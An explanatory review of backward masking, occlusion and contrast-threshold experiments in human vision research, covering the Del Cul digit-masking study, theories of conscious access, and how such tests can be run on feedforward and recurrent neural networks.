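# Backward masking, occlusion and contrast-threshold experiments on artificial vision networks

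## What are these experiments, and why run them on networks?

Backward masking, occlusion and contrast-threshold experiments come from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how perception depends on the physical properties of a stimulus. The experimenter makes an image harder to see in controlled steps, by showing a second image just after it, hiding part of it, or fading it towards the background. Psychologists use these experiments to find the limits of human vision. Researchers now run the same tests on artificial neural networks, partly to judge whether the networks are good models of the visual system and partly because masking is one of the main tools in the study of consciousness.

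*Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* (Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene, 2007) describes a typical masking trial. The participant looks at a small cross on a black screen. A digit (1, 4, 6 or 9) appears for 16 milliseconds at one of four places around the cross. Between 16 and 100 milliseconds after the digit's onset, two Ms and two Es appear around the spot where it was and stay for 250 milliseconds. After a pause, the participant has to say whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5, even if there seemed to be no digit. The participant then rates how visible the digit was by moving a cursor along a horizontal bar labelled "not seen" at the left end and "maximal visibility" at the right. There are 592 trials, and in 80 of them the letters appear without a digit.

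### Masking, occlusion and contrast

The letters are a mask. Enns and Di Lollo (2000) define masking as a loss of visibility in one object, the target, caused by a second object nearby in space or time. In backward masking, the mask comes after the target. Del Cul and colleagues varied the stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA), which is the time from the onset of the target to the onset of the mask. Their screen refreshed 60 times a second, so their six SOAs, from 16 to 100 milliseconds, correspond to one to six frames. The digit stayed on for one frame throughout.

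A pattern mask covers the target's position, so the contours of the two images overlap, while a metacontrast mask fits closely around the target without touching it. Many experimenters use masking only to limit how long a target is available. Enns and Di Lollo counted 14 such articles among the 93 on vision in one 1999 volume of a perception journal, compared with five that studied masking itself. Most researchers who use masks as a tool assume that the mask interrupts processing of the target, but Ansorge, Francis and colleagues (2008) point out in *Visual masking and the dynamics of human perception, cognition, and consciousness* that the field has no agreed theory of how masks work.

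In an occlusion experiment, the experimenter hides part of an object and asks what the object is. The visibility level is the percentage of the object left showing. Some experimenters delete or fade out parts of the picture, and others cover them with something else. Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue that deletion poorly imitates natural scenes, where one object stands in front of another. A real occluder hides features of the target, as deletion does, but it also adds its own contours, so the observer has to work out which edges belong to which object.

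Contrast is the difference between the lightest and darkest parts of a pattern, divided by their sum. It runs from 0 for an even grey to 1 for pure black and white. The usual test pattern is a grating of light and dark stripes, which the experimenter fades until the observer can barely detect it. The lowest detectable contrast is the contrast threshold. Contrast sensitivity is the inverse of the threshold, so someone who can just detect a grating at 0.01 contrast has a sensitivity of 100. Sensitivity depends on how fine the stripes are, so researchers usually plot it against spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles in each degree of the visual field.

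### The psychometric function

All three methods produce the same kind of graph. On the horizontal axis is the stimulus variable (SOA, visibility level or contrast), on the vertical axis the observer's performance, and the curve that relates them is the psychometric function. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, write it in a form that most later work shares:

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x; α, β)

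Here x is the stimulus value and ψ(x) is the probability of a correct answer. F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and its parameters α and β set where it rises and how steeply. The guess rate γ is the probability of a correct answer from an observer who sees nothing, which is 0.5 when there are two possible answers. The lapse rate λ accounts for mistakes unrelated to the stimulus, such as those caused by blinking.

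The threshold is the value of x at which F reaches a stated level, by default one half. With two possible answers and a lapse rate of 0.02, accuracy ranges from 50% (guessing) to 98%, so the default threshold is the halfway point, where the observer is right 74% of the time. Del Cul and colleagues instead use the inflection point, where the curve is steepest. The two definitions give the same value for a symmetrical S-curve. The slope is the gradient at the threshold and measures how abruptly performance changes.

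Slope is the more easily distorted of the two numbers, which matters for any argument that depends on how sudden a transition is. Wichmann and Hill give an example with six blocks of about 50 trials each. In the last block, where the stimulus is strong, the observer gets the first 49 trials right, then blinks and gets the fiftieth wrong. That one error cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560 if the analyst has fixed the lapse rate at zero, but barely changes it if the lapse rate is free to vary a little.

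Comparing people and networks on the same graph also requires accounting for the guess rate. A person who judges whether a digit is larger or smaller than 5 would be right 50% of the time by guessing, while a network that picks one of ten digits would be right 10% of the time, so the same raw accuracy means very different things on the two tasks. The spread in the curves can also have different sources. A person can give different answers to the same display on different trials, whereas most trained networks give the same answer to the same image every time, so the spread in their curves comes from differences between images or from noise that the researchers add.

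### Answering correctly and reporting that one saw

The participant in the digit experiment responds twice. The comparison with 5 has a right answer, so its accuracy measures objective performance. The position of the cursor measures subjective visibility, the participant's own report of how well they saw the target, which can't be marked right or wrong.

A person can insist that there was no digit and still do better than chance when forced to guess. *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* (Lamme, 2020) therefore distinguishes objective from subjective invisibility. A stimulus is objectively invisible when the observer cannot tell its presence from its absence at all, so that d′ ("d-prime"), the usual statistical measure of this ability, is zero. It is subjectively invisible when d′ is above zero but the observer reports having seen nothing. The threshold for subjective invisibility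 depends on how the experimenter asks. The perceptual awareness scale, which is commonly used, has four steps from no sensation through a weak glimpse to a clear image, and different wordings of the steps give different thresholds. Experimenters can also ask observers to rate their confidence in each answer. If observers are no more confident when right than when wrong, they have no insight into their own performance, which some researchers count as a third criterion for unconscious processing.

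An ordinary image-recognition network provides only the objective measure. It has a readout, a classifier that turns its internal activity into an answer that researchers can score, but it has no way to rate how visible the image was. Researchers can train a second readout to produce a confidence or visibility rating, but then they have to argue that its output corresponds to a human report and is not just another classification.

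### How the two kinds of network process an image

A feedforward network passes an image through a series of layers once, in one direction. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each pixel in a small patch by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The second layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and so on up to the readout. Training adjusts the weights until the answers are right. In a convolutional network, the standard type for images, the units at every position share one set of weights, so the network can detect a feature anywhere in the image if it can detect it in one corner.

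A recurrent network also has loops. Lateral connections link units within a layer, and top-down connections run from a later layer back to an earlier one. Because of the loops the network's activity can change while the image stays the same, and it makes sense to speak of the state of the network at a given time step. The general rule is

h(t) = f(W h(t−1), x(t))

where h(t) is the activity of all the units at time step t, x(t) is the image at that step, W holds the weights of the connections between units, and f stands for the summing and the nonlinearity. What the network does now depends on what it receives now and on what it was doing a moment ago. In the version that Spoerer and colleagues built, each unit adds up to three sums: one over the layer below at the current step, one over its own layer at the previous step, and one over the layer above at the previous step. At the very first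 step there is no previous activity, so the last two sums are zero and the network behaves like a feedforward one. That first pass is the counterpart of what neuroscientists call the feedforward sweep.

To train or analyse such a network, researchers unroll it into a much deeper feedforward network. They draw one copy of the whole network for each time step, with the same weights in every copy, and replace each loop with an arrow from one copy to the next. Spoerer and colleagues used two hidden layers and four time steps. Without loops, an image undergoes two successive transformations before the readout. With top-down connections, the longest route through the unrolled network passes up through both layers at each of the four steps, returning to the first layer between steps, for a total of eight transformations. This total is the network's computational depth. It does not measure time in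 milliseconds, because a time step is just one update, and in some designs a signal needs a separate step for every layer it crosses.

The update rule also shows how to adapt masking to a network. Researchers set x(t) to the target for the first few steps and to the mask after that, and the SOA is the number of steps before the switch. Whether the target survives depends on how much of it h(t−1) still carries when the mask arrives. A feedforward network has no h(t−1), so it processes the target and the mask as two unrelated images, and the mask can't disrupt the processing of the target. To run a masking experiment on such a network, researchers must find a substitute for time, such as the number of layers. Occlusion and contrast experiments don't have this problem because they need only a single altered image.

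Researchers use networks because they are easier to control than a living brain. The primate visual pathway has about as many feedback connections as feedforward ones, as Spoerer and colleagues note, yet feedforward networks have been the dominant model of how it recognises objects. Researchers can remove a network's feedback with a line of code and read every unit at every step, whereas it is very hard to remove feedback from a living brain without changing anything else. Comparing networks with and without feedback still needs care, because adding loops also adds parameters. Adding both kinds of loop took the smallest network of Spoerer and colleagues from 9,898 adjustable parameters to 37,546, so they also built larger feedforward networks as controls, in case any advantage came from size alone.

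### Two theories of what a mask takes away

Dehaene and Changeux (2011) distinguish two senses of "conscious", being awake and being conscious of something in particular, such as a red light. Masking experiments study the second. The participant is awake throughout, but the digit may or may not reach conscious access, which means becoming available for report, reasoning and the control of action.

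Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s, and Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache later turned it into a hypothesis about neurons. As Dehaene (2026) described it in a recent lecture, many specialised processors, such as those for faces or spatial orientation, work in parallel. Only one coalition of them at a time sends its output to a workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all the others. A content becomes conscious by being broadcast. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues argue in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* that in the brain this requires ignition, in which recurrent loops suddenly amplify a representation and then sustain it across regions that include the prefrontal and parietal cortex. Activity below the ignition threshold can still travel some way through the processors, but it soon dies out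 without loops to support it.

Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory requires less for consciousness than the workspace theory, which holds that there is no conscious content until the broadcast happens. Lamme writes in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006) that when an image reaches the eye, the feedforward sweep crosses each level of the visual cortex in about 10 milliseconds and the whole brain within 100 to 150 milliseconds. By then neurons have already responded to shapes, colours and even faces, but none of this is conscious. Conscious seeing begins when higher and lower visual areas start to exchange signals, which lets the brain bind scattered features into organised objects. If the exchange spreads to frontal and parietal areas, the person can also report what he or she sees. Lamme treats this as an addition to the experience, since the visual loops alone may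 be enough to produce it.

Masking suits both theories because both place consciousness after the feedforward sweep. A mask that appears a few hundredths of a second after the target should leave the target's sweep largely intact and disrupt the processing that follows, and the experimenter can adjust the SOA until the target is seen only some of the time. The theories disagree about what should then differ in the brain. According to Del Cul and colleagues, the workspace theory implies that early visual activity should be nearly the same for seen and unseen digits, with a sharp divergence later that involves the prefrontal cortex, while Lamme's account implies that reports should track earlier activity at the back of the brain. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, warn that if seen targets have a long SOA and unseen ones a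 short SOA, the difference in the displays may be enough to change brain activity. A cleaner comparison keeps the display fixed near threshold and sorts the trials by what people report.

Testing networks raises two questions in this dispute. The first is a matter of measurement: does a network's recognition collapse nonlinearly as SOA, visibility level or contrast falls, as a threshold would suggest, and does a mask impair recognition by disrupting late, recurrent processing? The second is what a match with human curves would mean. A network might stop recognizing the digit at the same point as a person because something in it resembles ignition, or the loops that Lamme describes. It might also do so because its first layers blur the digit and the letters together, in which case it shares a limit of human eyesight and the match has no bearing on conscious access.

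## Does human perception of a masked target switch on at a threshold?

In the digit experiment, perception of the masked target switched on at a threshold SOA of about 44 milliseconds, although a recent repeat of the task found a more gradual rise. Del Cul and colleagues tested twelve young adults and recorded their brains' electrical activity during the task. Researchers can therefore compare a network with both the curve of participants' answers and reports and the sequence of events in their brains.

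### What people answered and what they reported

The six SOAs (16, 33, 50, 66, 83 and 100 milliseconds) came in random order. Each had 64 trials, except for 50 and 66 milliseconds, which had 128 because pilot work had led the researchers to expect a mixture of seen and unseen digits there. Participants had to wait 800 milliseconds before responding, which separated the brain's response to the digit from the activity involved in pressing a key. The cursor on the visibility scale started at a random position, and its 21 possible positions made it easy for participants to report a half-seen digit.

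Participants put the cursor above the lowest quarter of the rating scale on 0.3% of trials with no digit and on 97.4% of trials at the longest SOA. At the SOAs in between, ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, with a dip around the 25% mark. Del Cul and colleagues used that mark as the border between "not seen" and "seen" and calculated the percentage of seen trials at each SOA.

This percentage changed little between 16 and 33 milliseconds, rose steeply from 33 to 66, and then levelled off. Accuracy in comparing the digit with 5 followed a similar curve. The researchers fitted an S-curve to each participant's data and found a mean threshold of 43.9 milliseconds (SD 10.5) for subjective visibility and 40.8 milliseconds (SD 12.4) for objective performance. People who needed a longer SOA to report the digit generally also needed a longer one to judge it correctly. The exception was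 one participant with an ordinary subjective threshold of 52 milliseconds who judged 83% of the digits correctly at an SOA of 33. Averaging over people with such different thresholds makes the curve look flatter than any one person's, so a network is better compared with the individual fits.

At SOAs of 50 and 66 milliseconds, participants answered clearly better than chance about digits they then rated as not seen. At 16 and 33 milliseconds, their accuracy on such digits was not reliably above chance, though at 33 it came close (p = 0.059). Del Cul and colleagues liken the above-chance accuracy to blindsight, in which patients respond correctly to things they report not seeing. However, "not seen" covers the lowest quarter of the rating scale, which includes ratings a little above zero, so a faint glimpse may explain some of these correct answers.

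### The test for nonlinearity

The researchers needed a way to tell whether a brain response follows the same S-shape as the reports, because almost any response to the digit will grow somewhat as the mask comes later. They compared the rise in the middle of the SOA range with the rises on either side. If A(s) is the size of the response at an SOA of s milliseconds, the test is whether

D = [A(66) − A(33)] − [A(33) − A(16)] − [A(83) − A(66)]

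is greater than zero. In other words, the rise from 33 to 66 milliseconds must exceed the rises from 16 to 33 and from 66 to 83 combined. The middle interval covers two frames of the screen and the outer ones cover one frame each, so a response that grows in a straight line gives D = 0.

For example, if a hypothetical observer sees 5%, 15%, 85% and 95% of the digits at the four SOAs, the middle rise is 70 points and the outer rises total 20, so D is 50. If a second observer sees 10%, 50%, 85% and 95%, the middle rise is 35 points and the outer rises total 50, so D is −15. The second observer's curve climbs early and then flattens, and several of the brain responses had this shape.

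The test has two limitations that matter for networks. First, it works only if the threshold lies between 33 and 66 milliseconds. A curve that jumped from 0% to 100% between 16 and 33 milliseconds would fail, with D at −100, even though no curve could be more abrupt. To apply the test to a network, researchers have to choose four SOAs, in time steps, around that network's own threshold. Second, a smooth, fairly gentle S-curve also passes, so a positive D doesn't show that perception has only two states.

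### A repeat with a gentler curve

Ilksoy, de la Fuente and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the role of beta and gamma tACS in visual processing*, gave 31 people almost the same task, with SOAs from 16.7 to 83.3 milliseconds. They mainly wanted to know whether weak alternating currents applied to the scalp would change performance. Both accuracy and reported visibility rose gradually with SOA, without the sudden increase seen in the earlier experiment. The currents had no significant effect on reported visibility, so they are unlikely to explain why it rose gradually.

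Ilksoy and colleagues adjusted the contrast of the digit for each person, aiming to make half the digits visible at an SOA of 50 milliseconds, but people saw about half of them at 33 milliseconds. They first suggest that the task was too easy, so that many digits were already visible at the shortest SOAs and the flat lower part of the S-curve would lie mostly outside the range they tested. They also consider that perception may be gradual, and that people's understanding of the instructions may affect the shape of the curve. Participants answered only yes or no to whether they had seen the digit, so it is impossible to check whether the experiences themselves came in degrees.

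Other experiments have found many intermediate ratings. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* lists masked words, masked geometrical shapes and low-contrast gratings among the stimuli that people often rate as partly visible. The threshold also depends on the stimuli. *The Emergence of Visual Awareness* points out that a mask hides a target more effectively when the two share features, so the 44-millisecond threshold for digits among letters need not hold for photographs followed by noise. A fair comparison would give the network and the people the same targets and masks, and would compare the shapes of their curves before looking for a match at any particular SOA.

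### Separating the digit's response from the mask's

Del Cul and colleagues recorded the voltage at 128 scalp electrodes and averaged it over many trials of the same kind. Averaging cancels activity unrelated to the stimulus and leaves a series of waves called the event-related potential. But the digit and the letters each evoke such waves, and the two series overlap at these SOAs.

To separate the responses to the digit and the mask, the researchers first aligned all the recordings to the onset of the mask, so that the waves it evoked fell at the same moment at every SOA. They then subtracted the average of the recordings made with a mask but no digit, and realigned the results to the onset of the digit. As a check, they looked at an early negative wave, the N1, and found that it peaked at the same time after the digit at every SOA, as it should if the digit caused it.

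Subtracting the mask-only response assumes that the brain responds to the letters in the same way whether or not a digit came first, which was only partly true. Two of the waves evoked by the mask were large at short SOAs and shrank as the SOA grew. The subtraction therefore removed too much at long SOAs and left two false peaks. The researchers could recognise these peaks as false because their timing followed the mask and not the digit. They attribute the shrinkage to competition between the two stimuli. The same subtraction on a network has this problem too, because a network with nonlinear units doesn't respond to two images with the sum of its responses to each.

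### Which brain responses follow the reports

Five waves evoked by the digit remained. In their names, P stands for positive voltage and N for negative. The starting times below are approximate and come from reconstructing where in the cortex the activity arose.

| Wave | Start after digit onset | Change as SOA grows | Passes the nonlinearity test | Differs between seen and unseen digits at an SOA of 50 ms |
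|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1a | 85 ms | No significant change | No | No |
| P1b | 115 ms | Grows | No | No |
| N1 | 150 ms | No significant change | No | No |
| N2 | 180 ms | Grows and lasts longer | No | No |
| P3 | 270–300 ms | Grows | Yes | Yes |

The P1a and the N1 show that signals from an unseen digit travel far into the visual system. In the middle of the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, the first burst of activity was equally strong at every SOA from 33 milliseconds upwards, even without the few seen trials at 33. At the shortest SOA, however, the digit evoked little activity beyond the early visual areas at the back of the brain. Del Cul and colleagues suggest that some of the masking at this SOA may take place before the signal reaches the cortex. A network that failed only at its shortest SOA might be reproducing this early interference, which has little to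 do with conscious access.

The mask appears to cut the N2 wave short. The wave began at a fixed time after the digit and ended later when the mask came later. The paper describes its end as tied to the mask, but each extra millisecond of SOA delayed the end by only 0.55 milliseconds. If the mask alone determined the end, the delay would be a full millisecond. The reconstruction shows the interruption more clearly in the rear part of the ventral temporal cortex, where activity collapsed about 180 milliseconds after the mask appeared. Further forward in the temporal lobe, activity dipped briefly or carried on, especially at long SOAs.

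The N2 grew with SOA, mostly between 16 and 50 milliseconds, and then flattened. Only the P3, a broad positive wave that peaks around 370 milliseconds, had a D significantly above zero. A significant result for only one wave doesn't show that the two differ, so the researchers also compared them directly. D was larger for the P3 than for the N2 (p = 0.021), and remained so after they corrected for the P3's greater size (p = 0.039).

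A second analysis does not use the nonlinearity test. Del Cul and colleagues took the trials with an SOA of 50 milliseconds and sorted them by whether the participant reported seeing the digit. The display was the same on all these trials, which removes the confound that Stockart and colleagues warn about in masking experiments. Activity on seen and unseen trials was indistinguishable for about 270 milliseconds, then differed until about 400 milliseconds, with a larger P3 for seen digits.

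In this comparison, even unseen digits produced significantly larger waves than trials with no digit at every stage except the N2, including a small late wave, the P3. In the reconstruction, this activity fell almost to zero within about 500 milliseconds. Seeing the digit therefore went with a sudden strengthening of late activity that was already weakly present. To match this result, a network's late stages need not be inactive when it misses a target.

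The reconstruction also suggests where the strengthening occurs. Until about 300 milliseconds, activity moved forward from the back of the brain and grew roughly in proportion to SOA. Then a burst appeared in the lower part of the prefrontal cortex, and the visual areas became active again at the same time. The burst occurred in both hemispheres, whichever side the digit had been on. Del Cul and colleagues see this as the ignition that workspace theory predicts. But many different patterns of activity in the cortex can produce the same voltages on the scalp, so the timing is more certain than the location.

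The statistics are not strong either. The researchers tested several waves in twelve people, only nine of whom had enough trials of both kinds to compare seen and unseen digits. They accept that the P3 result could be a false positive, but think this unlikely because two separate analyses agree and the theory had predicted the result. The lack of an early difference is weaker evidence still, since scalp recordings could easily miss a small one. Researchers also dispute whether the P3 reflects conscious access or preparation for the report, a question that Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) address in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*.

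In *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report*, Lozito, Lasaponara and colleagues (2026) found a similar late difference without using a mask. They analysed recordings from ten epilepsy patients who looked for a faint grating, with its contrast set so that they would see it about half the time. Seen gratings evoked a more positive voltage than unseen ones over the front of the head between 350 and 500 milliseconds. Electrodes inside the brain recorded a brief early response and a gradual build-up from about 230 to 490 milliseconds, and the build-up predicted the scalp difference better. The scalp electrodes were mostly at the front, so the study could have missed an earlier difference at the back. The analysis also left out seen gratings whose tilt the patient misjudged but kept all the unseen ones, which may have exaggerated the difference between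 seen and unseen gratings.

### Recordings from inside the brain

Electrodes inside the brain better show where a masked stimulus has effects and how long they last. In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (2009), Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues tested ten patients who had electrodes implanted to find the source of their epilepsy. A word appeared for 29 milliseconds after a row of hash signs, followed by a row of ampersands for 400 milliseconds in the masked condition and by nothing in the unmasked condition. The patients had to say whether the word was threatening, such as "danger", or neutral, such as "cousin". Other trials had a blank in place of the word, and the researchers subtracted the activity recorded on those trials to isolate the word's effect, much as in the digit experiment.

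Mean d′ was 0.02 for masked words and 2.24 for unmasked ones, so by this measure the masked words were objectively invisible, not merely unreported. Masked words still affected 43 of the 176 recording sites (24.4%), compared with 121 (68.8%) for unmasked words. The difference was greatest in the frontal lobe, where masked words affected 6 of 19 sites and unmasked words affected 18. The effects of masked words lasted 60 milliseconds on average, compared with 378 for unmasked words.

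For roughly the first 200 milliseconds, masked and unmasked words evoked similar activity in the visual areas. The responses then began to differ, at 215 milliseconds in the occipital lobe at the back of the brain, 275 in the temporal lobe and 347 in the frontal lobe. Both kinds of word strengthened fast oscillations of 50 to 100 cycles per second between 100 and 200 milliseconds, but only unmasked words did so between 300 and 500 milliseconds.

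Gaillard and colleagues also measured communication between sites. Between 300 and 500 milliseconds, slower oscillations, of 13 to 30 cycles per second, synchronized across distant parts of the brain for unmasked words but not for masked ones. They also measured Granger causality, which is how much the past signal at one site helps predict the signal at another, beyond what the second site's own past can predict. In the same period, it rose in both directions between the back and the front of the brain, and only for unmasked words. The results fit the idea of a broadcast, though in simulations of the workspace the synchrony had occurred at higher frequencies, around 40 cycles per second.

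Two findings were unexpected. Between 200 and 300 milliseconds, influence from front to back outweighed influence from back to front for masked words but not for unmasked ones. The researchers suggest that the patients were straining to make out the hidden word. If so, some top-down activity can occur without conscious access, and finding it in a network would not be enough to show such access. Also, about a quarter of the effects of masked words were still detectable around 600 to 700 milliseconds after the word, although the workspace model predicts that unconscious activity dies out quickly.

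The study cannot show whether there is a threshold, because it compared only two conditions, one far below any threshold and the other far above it. Del Cul and colleagues had warned against such comparisons two years earlier. In their data, comparing only heavy and light masking would have made the P1b and the N2 look like signs of conscious perception, and only the full range of SOAs showed otherwise. Removing the mask also changes the display. Patients could do the task only when they could see the word, so some of the late activity may reflect the decision. The frontal results come from two patients, and no patient had electrodes in the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex. The recordings do provide direct evidence that visible words have longer and more widespread effects than masked ones.

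### A checklist for networks

A network that reproduced the whole human pattern would have the following features:

- Its accuracy follows an S-curve as SOA increases, and so does the output of a separate readout trained to report visibility. The two thresholds lie close together.
- Near the threshold, it classifies some targets correctly that the visibility readout reports as unseen.
- Its visibility ratings gather at the two ends of the scale. This is the least secure item, since people do it in some tasks and not in others.
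- Its first responses to the target are nearly the same at every SOA except the shortest.
- An intermediate response grows with SOA without tracing the S-curve. It starts at a fixed time after the target and ends sooner if the mask comes sooner.
- D is positive for a late response and not for earlier ones, using SOAs chosen around the network's own threshold.
- When the target, mask and SOA stay the same, activity on seen and unseen trials is alike at first and diverges only at a late stage. Most networks need added noise for this test.
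- Late activity spreads through most of the network and outlasts the brief response to a masked target.

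## What does a backward mask interrupt in the brain?

A backward mask cuts short the later response to a target. At very short SOAs it can also damage the initial feedforward sweep, and at SOAs of around 50 milliseconds it leaves time for some recurrent processing. Researchers who compare people viewing masked images with neural networks usually assume that the mask leaves the feedforward sweep intact and removes the recurrent processing that follows. A person looking at a masked photograph may therefore work less like a feedforward network than these comparisons assume.

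The assumption that a backward mask interrupts feedback rests on timing. The mask's signals take much the same route as the target's, so a mask that appears 40 milliseconds after the target should reach each visual area roughly 40 milliseconds after it. Every area then has about that long to respond to the target alone and pass the result on. Rolls, Tovée and Panzeri (1999) note in *The Neurophysiology of Backward Visual Masking* that each stage of the visual cortex adds only about 10 to 15 milliseconds, so the next area starts responding to the target well before the mask's signals reach the previous one. Feedback has to travel to a higher area and back, and by the time it returns, the early area may already be responding to the mask.

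### Rival explanations of masking

Lamme and others hold that the mask interrupts feedback. The main evidence comes from the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Each V1 neuron responds first to the contents of a small patch of the image, its receptive field. Slightly later, its activity also depends on whether the patch belongs to a figure or to the background, which can't be determined from the patch alone. *Common-onset masking terminates the temporal evolution of orientation repulsion* summarises recordings from macaques in which a mask at intermediate SOAs weakened this figure-ground difference but left the neurons' preference for particular orientations intact. How well the animals detected the figure depended more on the figure-ground difference than on the orientation preference. *Population responses in V1 encodes stimulus visibility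 in backward masking* (Dennis, Edelman-Klapper and colleagues, 2025) also reports a smaller figure-ground difference at short SOAs, where the monkeys were slower and less accurate.

A rival explanation is lateral inhibition, in which neurons that respond to the mask suppress nearby neurons that respond to the target. Macknik and Martinez-Conde (2008) defend this view in *The role of feedback in visual masking and visual processing*. Many visual neurons fire one burst when a stimulus appears and another, the after-discharge, when it disappears. They argue that a backward mask hides the target by suppressing the after-discharge that the target produces.

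Their best evidence comes from experiments that varied the durations of the target and the mask. In 25 people, masking was strongest when the mask ended about 100 milliseconds after the target ended, regardless of the time between their onsets. In monkey V1, the timing of the after-discharge shifted with the end of the target. Feedback triggered by the target's onset could not produce that shift. Experiments that keep both durations fixed, as the digit task did, can't separate the effects of onsets from those of endings.

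These results show that one kind of late activity is not feedback, but a mask could still disrupt feedback. They therefore don't rule out Lamme's account, although Macknik and Martinez-Conde conclude that they do. The mask in their key recording also lay largely outside the neurons' receptive field, whereas a pattern mask overlaps the target.

Their doubts about the figure-ground evidence are better supported. Eye movements may have produced some of the difference between figure and background responses in the original recordings by moving the receptive field across the figure's border. *Masking of Figure-Ground Texture and Single Targets by Surround Inhibition* describes a simulation without feedback in which figure-ground activity still disappeared as the SOA shortened. The mask inhibited responses to the figure and reduced the inhibition of responses to the background until the two were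 alike.

The brain may also blend the target and the mask. Neurons keep responding after a brief image disappears, so their responses to two images shown in quick succession can overlap. *A dynamic spatiotemporal normalization model captures perceptual and neural effects* describes a model in which neurons scale down one another's responses. The model produced backward masking only when the response to the target lasted long enough to overlap with the response to the mask.

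These explanations have different implications for the role of recurrence in networks. Blending doesn't require recurrence, and would also impair a feedforward network given the average of the two images. Lateral inhibition is harder to classify. Macknik and Martinez-Conde call it feedforward because it needs no signals from higher areas, but *Beyond core object recognition* classifies it as recurrent. If recurrence includes lateral connections, as it does in the networks of Spoerer and colleagues, a mask could disrupt recurrence without affecting top-down feedback.

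More than one explanation of masking may be right. Ansorge and colleagues report that single-cell studies have found both weaker and stronger activity under masking. They suggest that masking may happen at many places in the brain and in several ways.

### How inhibition and feedback can work together

In *A computational investigation of feedforward and feedback processing in metacontrast backward masking*, Silverstein (2015) simulated V1 and the next visual area, V2, to test whether inhibition and lost feedback could both contribute to masking. The smaller of the two versions has 39,424 model neurons that fire spikes like real ones. Each area stores 18 patterns, each a set of ten small columns of cells wired so that activity in some columns spreads to the others.

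The target stimulates four of a pattern's ten columns for 20 milliseconds. These columns must then activate the other six, which usually takes 25 to 50 milliseconds or longer. The mask arrives 20 to 120 milliseconds after the target and stimulates columns that belong to other patterns. Those columns inhibit the target's columns through inhibitory cells, so a pattern still building up may die out. Feedback from V2 counteracts this by exciting the target's pattern in V1 again, but the round trip takes at least 25 to 40 milliseconds.

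Silverstein assumed that a target could be consciously perceived only if its pattern became fully active in both areas, and ran 25 trials with the feedback connections and 25 without. The mask suppressed targets in both conditions, so inhibition alone was enough to produce masking, but more targets survived with feedback. In this simulation, the mask succeeds if it suppresses the target before the feedback arrives, so it doesn't have to block the feedback.

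The simulation also produced the two masking curves seen in people, known as type A and type B. With a strong mask, masking was strongest at the shortest SOA and then declined (type A). With a weaker mask, or with a line on each side of a target line, masking tended to be strongest at an intermediate SOA (type B). A network tested with a metacontrast mask could therefore have a U-shaped accuracy curve instead of an S-shaped one, and this would not count against it as a model of human vision.

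These results show that the two mechanisms can combine, but not how much each contributes in people. Silverstein says the real strengths of the connections between V1 and V2 are poorly understood. The targets were also abstract points and lines, not pictures of objects.

### How neurons respond to a masked target

A backward mask cuts short the firing of visual neurons in monkeys. In two macaques, Rolls and colleagues studied neurons in the temporal cortex that responded much more strongly to faces than to anything else. They showed a face for 16 milliseconds, followed by a mask. Without an effective mask, the neurons typically fired for 200 to 300 milliseconds, long after the face had gone. When the mask began 20 milliseconds after the face appeared, they fired for about 30 milliseconds.

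The researchers then calculated how much information, in bits, a single neuron's firing gave about which face was shown. One bit is enough to distinguish two equally likely faces. The average over 15 neurons was 0.30 bits without an effective mask, 0.16 at an SOA of 40 milliseconds and 0.10 at 20. People who saw the same images had to pick the right face out of six. After correction for guessing, they were right 97% of the time at 40 milliseconds and 50% at 20.

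About 30 milliseconds of firing in each area is therefore enough for a person to identify a face fairly often, which supports the idea that a brief sweep carries a lot of information. But accuracy can stay nearly perfect even when the mask disrupts the brain's response. At 40 milliseconds, people made almost no mistakes, although the mask had removed nearly half of the information in each neuron's firing.

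Kovács, Vogels and Orban (1995) found that most of the shape-selective neurons they recorded in the same part of the macaque brain still responded selectively to masked shapes that neither people nor monkeys could tell apart. The responses were brief, because the mask either interrupted them or set off its own response that replaced them. The researchers explain masking by the reduced number of spikes, since telling shapes apart reliably requires adding up a neuron's spikes over time.

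The interruption theory of masking, in which the mask cuts neurons' firing short, doesn't depend on feedback. Local loops may keep the neurons firing, as Rolls and colleagues suggest. But a later stage that only added up spikes from the stage below would also do worse if the mask ended those spikes early.

Recordings from people raise more doubt about whether the sweep survives. In *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex*, Vanhoyland, Janssen and Theys (2025) placed five electrode arrays in the brains of four neurosurgical patients, in a region that responds to shapes and objects. The patients saw a picture for 16 milliseconds, followed by a patterned mask at varying delays. The researchers trained a decoder, a simple classifier, to predict from the neurons' activity what kind of picture was shown.

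At delays of 16 to 32 milliseconds, the decoder failed on every array. It began to succeed at 50 to 66 milliseconds on two arrays and at 83 to 100 on a third. Without a mask, activity on the first two arrays had been enough to classify the same brief pictures, so an early mask had removed information there. However, the decoder used 100-millisecond windows of activity, which could obscure a selective 30-millisecond burst like those in the monkeys.

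The neurons' responses gave some support to both blending and interruption. On two arrays that responded strongly to the mask, the responses to picture and mask merged into one peak at short delays. On two others that responded weakly to it, no clear peak appeared until the delay reached 66 milliseconds. Vanhoyland and colleagues favour interruption, because an early mask cut off the responses of selective neurons.

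The Allen Institute's *Delving into the science of a mystifying optical illusion* (2023) describes an experiment in which Sam Gale, Shawn Olsen, Christof Koch and colleagues trained 16 mice to turn a small wheel towards the side where a target image had flashed. When a mask followed on both sides of the screen, the mice often chose wrongly, but the researchers could predict the target's side almost perfectly from activity in V1. When they used light to silence V1 as the mask appeared, after the target's signals had come in, the mice chose correctly again.

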